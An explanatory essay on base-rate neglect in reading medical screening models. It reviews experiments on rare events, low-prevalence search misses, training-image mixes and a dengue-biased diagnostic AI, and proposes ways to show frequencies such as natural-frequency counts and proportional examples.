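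Small samples explain much of this. Hertwig and colleagues found that the students stopped after a median of 15 clicks, or around seven per button. In the first problem, 18 of the 25 students who clicked never saw the 32 points. Across all six problems, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. This affected their choices. When the rare event was a win, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the gamble that contained it 23% of the time, compared with 58% for the other students.

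Similarly, most doctors who read 20 randomly chosen patient records would see no cases of the illness. The others would see at least one, so the illness would appear to them to affect 5% of people or more. Hardly any doctor would get an accurate impression of its frequency from her own sample, even though the samples would be right on average.

Students also seemed to give recent draws more weight. The outcomes from the second half of a student's clicks predicted the final choice 75% of the time, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so favoring recent draws could lead people to underweight it even after a large sample. This also suggests that the order of the records matters, since a doctor who reads the only ill patient's record last may remember the illness as more common than one who reads it first.

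Researchers disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events. According to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that it could, since people with small samples see rare events too seldom. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events beyond what sampling error explains. If Fox and Hadar are right, software can prevent the problem by showing the rare case in proportion to its true frequency. But if people also discount what they have seen, the doctor would still treat the illness as too unlikely even with a proportional display.

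The gambles are only an analogy for patients. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, and even the rarest event in their problems, at 2.5%, was more common than the illness. Their students also chose between gambles without estimating probabilities, so the results are about how much weight people give an event, not directly about how frequent they believe it is.

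### Searching for something that is hardly ever there

Rarity affects what people notice as well as what they expect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tool appeared in one picture in ten, and 30% when it appeared in one in a hundred. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

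Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the same effect in a hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of all mammograms showed cancer. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session.

| | In the clinic (about 1% with cancer) | In the laboratory (50% with cancer) |
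|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one radiologist found each of the other eight. The difference in false alarms was not statistically significant. Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that laboratory reports had no consequences for patients. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because they would expect radiologists to try harder with apparently real patients.

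A likely explanation is that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the usual pattern as fewer hits and fewer false alarms, which suggests that people set a more cautious threshold and search for less time. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur's team in which prevalence did not affect how well radiologists could tell ill patients from healthy ones overall, a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. If this explanation is right, radiologists who miss more cancers in the clinic are still able to see them.

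People do not always miss targets more often when the targets are rare. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013) found no increase in misses, even among novices, when lesions in medical images were rare. It suggests that the task may have been too easy, since people made few errors of any kind.

Very rare targets may be an even greater problem. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Mitroff and Biggs in which people played a game that involved spotting 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff points out that about one mammogram in 100 or 200 shows cancer, but any particular sign of cancer may be ten times rarer.

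These studies did not involve explanations, but they apply to a doctor who checks the screening model for mistakes. Of the 9,425 patients the model doesn't flag, 20 (about 0.2%) are ill. If she reads their records the way people search pictures, she will probably overlook some of the 20, even if she would recognise all of them in a balanced set. She should do better with the flagged patients, because 14% of them are ill. Good examples of missed patients could teach her what to look for, but such patients would still be rare in her clinic.

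### What medical students learn from the mix

Medical teachers face the same choice between balanced and proportional displays. Most X-rays in a hospital are normal, but courses on reading them mostly use abnormal images because time is short and there are many diseases to cover. In *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of varying the mix of normal and abnormal images.

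In one study, 103 third-year medical students each practised on 20 chest X-rays with feedback and watched a video lecture, in either order. For some students, 30% of the practice images were normal, and for others, 70%. Twelve of the 20 practice images were the same for everyone. All students then took the same test, in which 12 of 20 images were normal. The figures below are averaged over the two orders.

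| | Practised on 30% normal images | Practised on 70% normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal images recognised as abnormal | 97% | 89% |
| Normal images recognised as normal | 56% | 70% |
| Abnormal images given the right diagnosis | 53% | 51% |

Students who had practised mostly on abnormal images called more of the test images abnormal, both correctly and incorrectly. Van Geel and colleagues report that Pusic and colleagues had earlier found the same trade-off among emergency residents, who already had some experience with medical images.

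The last row of the table matters most for the doctor's examples. The usual reason for showing many cases of illness is to teach people what illness looks like. The first group saw 14 abnormal images in practice and the second saw only six, yet both named the disease about equally well. The extra abnormal images seem to have changed how readily students said "abnormal" without teaching them much about the diseases. Eight extra images spread over eight diseases may be too few to teach this, so a larger set could still help.

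If these rates applied to 10,000 patients, of whom 1% were ill, the first group would find about eight more ill patients than the second and raise about 1,300 more false alarms. This is only an illustration, because people become more cautious when illness is rare, and 40% of the images in the students' test were abnormal.

The mix of cases also affects test results. In *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes*, Hardy, Flintham and Snaith (2016) found that radiographers recognised 87.1% of the abnormalities in a specially constructed set with many abnormal images, and 78.5% in a set that matched a normal clinical workload. A balanced forward-simulation test could overstate a doctor's understanding in the same way.

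Seeing a balanced set of examples with known diagnoses may make the doctor more alert to illness for a while, but it may also lead to more unnecessary biopsies. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's team to reduce misses of rare targets, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one worked, and it resembles showing the doctor a balanced set. The researchers interrupted the search with short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right. People then found more of the rare targets, but also raised more false alarms.

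### An AI that diagnoses too much dengue

None of these experiments involved a model's output, but a recent one did. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) varied how often each diagnosis appeared in an AI's advice. Participants saw long series of cases together with the AI's answers, although the experiment did not vary the mix of examples in an explanation.

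The 46 participants in the UK decided from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave an answer, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then change their answer. Beforehand, they read that the cold is the most common human disease, that influenza is also common and that dengue is very rare, with six locally acquired cases in Europe. Each participant judged 60 patients with an AI trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and 60 with an AI trained mostly on dengue cases. The researchers selected the patients so that each AI was right half the time.

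At first, people made some use of the base rates. Before seeing any advice on a patient, they chose dengue less often than a cold, although they chose influenza about as often as a cold. Seeing a diagnosis from the AI trained mostly on dengue then doubled the odds that they would choose dengue over a cold, relative to the effect of the balanced AI's advice. As they worked through the 60 patients with the dengue-trained AI, they also became more likely to choose dengue before seeing its advice, whereas with the balanced AI they became less likely to choose it.

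The change over time suggests that a series of cases can gradually override a base rate that people have read and understood. The evidence is not strong, because the analysis was exploratory and its reported p-value of 0.003 looks too small for its test statistic, which would normally correspond to about 0.015. The patients also came from artificial data with equal numbers of each disease, so the stated base rates did not describe them. Participants who came to expect more dengue were therefore not necessarily misjudging these patients, even though they were neglecting the base rates they had read.

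The imbalance also affected reliance. When people's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 55% of the time with the balanced AI, but only 12% of the time with the imbalanced one. Von Felten and colleagues think people noticed the constant diagnoses of dengue and began to ignore the AI. If so, people can detect an implausible mix and respond by distrusting all the advice, even when it is correct. A doctor who knows the illness is rare might react similarly to a display in which half of the patients have it.

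### Printing counts beside the cases

The arithmetic suggests a simple repair for the balanced display. Each of its 20 ill patients stands for five real ones, and each of its 20 healthy patients stands for 495. If the software prints these numbers, the doctor can multiply 16 flagged ill patients by five and one flagged healthy patient by 495, which gives 80 and 495 again. She could get the same information from only four records:

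| Record shown | Patients in this group, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Typical ill patient with a flag | 80 |
| Typical healthy patient with a flag | 495 |
| Typical ill patient without a flag | 20 |
| Typical healthy patient without a flag | 9,405 |

Readers can see what each group looks like from its records and how common it is from its count. Methods that weight their prototypes could supply rough counts automatically, but the designer would have to keep the four groups separate.

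Counts like these are natural frequencies, the numbers someone would get by going through the patients one by one and sorting them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argued that it is impossible to judge whether the mind can reason correctly about probabilities without considering the form in which it receives the information. The calculation is much simpler with natural frequencies. To find out how often a flag is right, the doctor needs only

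80 / (80 + 495).

With percentages, she needs

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.05).

Both give 14%, but in the first version the base rate is already part of the counts, so she can't forget it.

The simpler form helps experts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians gave correct answers 46% of the time when diagnostic problems used frequencies, and that the format helped in all four problems tested. Still, more than half of the answers were wrong. Psychologists disagree about why the format helps. Some think the whole numbers matter less than making it obvious that the flagged patients who are ill are a subset of all flagged patients.

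Not every count is a natural frequency. "The model flagged 16 of 20 ill patients and one of 20 healthy ones" uses whole numbers, but the designer chose both twenties, so the counts don't show the base rate. Fiedler's participants also learned from individual cases, which they could count, and still made errors when they had sampled by the criterion. Replacing percentages with counts from a balanced display therefore does not restore the base rate.

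The experiments on natural frequencies used written problems with no patient records beside the numbers. A detailed record may hold the doctor's attention while she skips the small number under it. A picture might be harder to skip. Von Felten and colleagues suggest icon arrays, grids of small figures with some coloured in, and cite studies in which these reduced base-rate neglect and improved judgements of medical risk, but they did not test the arrays with their AI. For the screening model, a grid of 100 figures with 14 coloured in would represent the flagged patients.

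### Showing the false alarms

The doctor could get a sense of the frequencies without reading any numbers if the software showed her flagged patients in the right proportion. There are about six false alarms for every correct flag, so seven records would be enough, one of an ill patient and six of healthy ones. The designer should set this ratio in advance, because seven flagged patients chosen at random would include no ill patients 35% of the time.

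This amounts to sampling by the predictor, the condition in which Fiedler's participants judged quite accurately. Of the displays that people can use without calculating, this one has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from a different task. The examples have to show correct flags and false alarms in the right ratio, however. Showing three of each suggests that a flag is right only half the time, though it is still more honest than showing only correct flags.

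Seven records are a lot for a doctor with little time, and six of them are false alarms. Seeing several false alarms may help her recognise them, which is useful because she will mostly meet false alarms. But the display contains no unflagged patients, so she can't learn from it which patients the model misses. If seven records are too many, the software could show one ill and one healthy patient in full and the other five as coloured dots, as Weerts and colleagues did with past transactions in their display for fraud analysts.

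### Stating the base rate separately

The easiest remedy is to put a sentence above the examples, such as "1 in 100 screened patients is ill". It takes a few seconds to read, but to work out how likely a flagged patient is to be ill, the doctor has to combine it with the rates at which the model flags ill and healthy people. Von Felten and colleagues note that even physicians often get this wrong, for example by giving the share of ill patients who test positive when asked how likely a patient who tests positive is to be ill.

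Doctors may use a base rate differently depending on how they learned it. Hertwig and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Weber's team in which doctors properly used base rates they knew from their own practice, but not those they were given as numbers. A newcomer to the screening programme may therefore make little use of a written base rate, even though doctors who have worked there for years may need it least.

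The software can save the doctor the calculation by stating the result: "Of every 100 patients the model flags, about 14 are ill." The figure must be for the doctor's own patients. In a specialist clinic where 10% of patients are ill, 64 of every 100 flagged patients would be ill if the model flagged ill and healthy people at the same rates as before.

The examples then don't have to show how reliable a flag is, so a balanced set becomes less risky. But the doctor still has to believe the sentence even though 16 of the 17 flags below it are right. In the dengue experiment, people had read the base rates before they started, but their answers still moved towards the AI's diagnoses. Putting the sentence beside each flag, where the doctor makes the decision, would probably be safer than showing it once above the examples.
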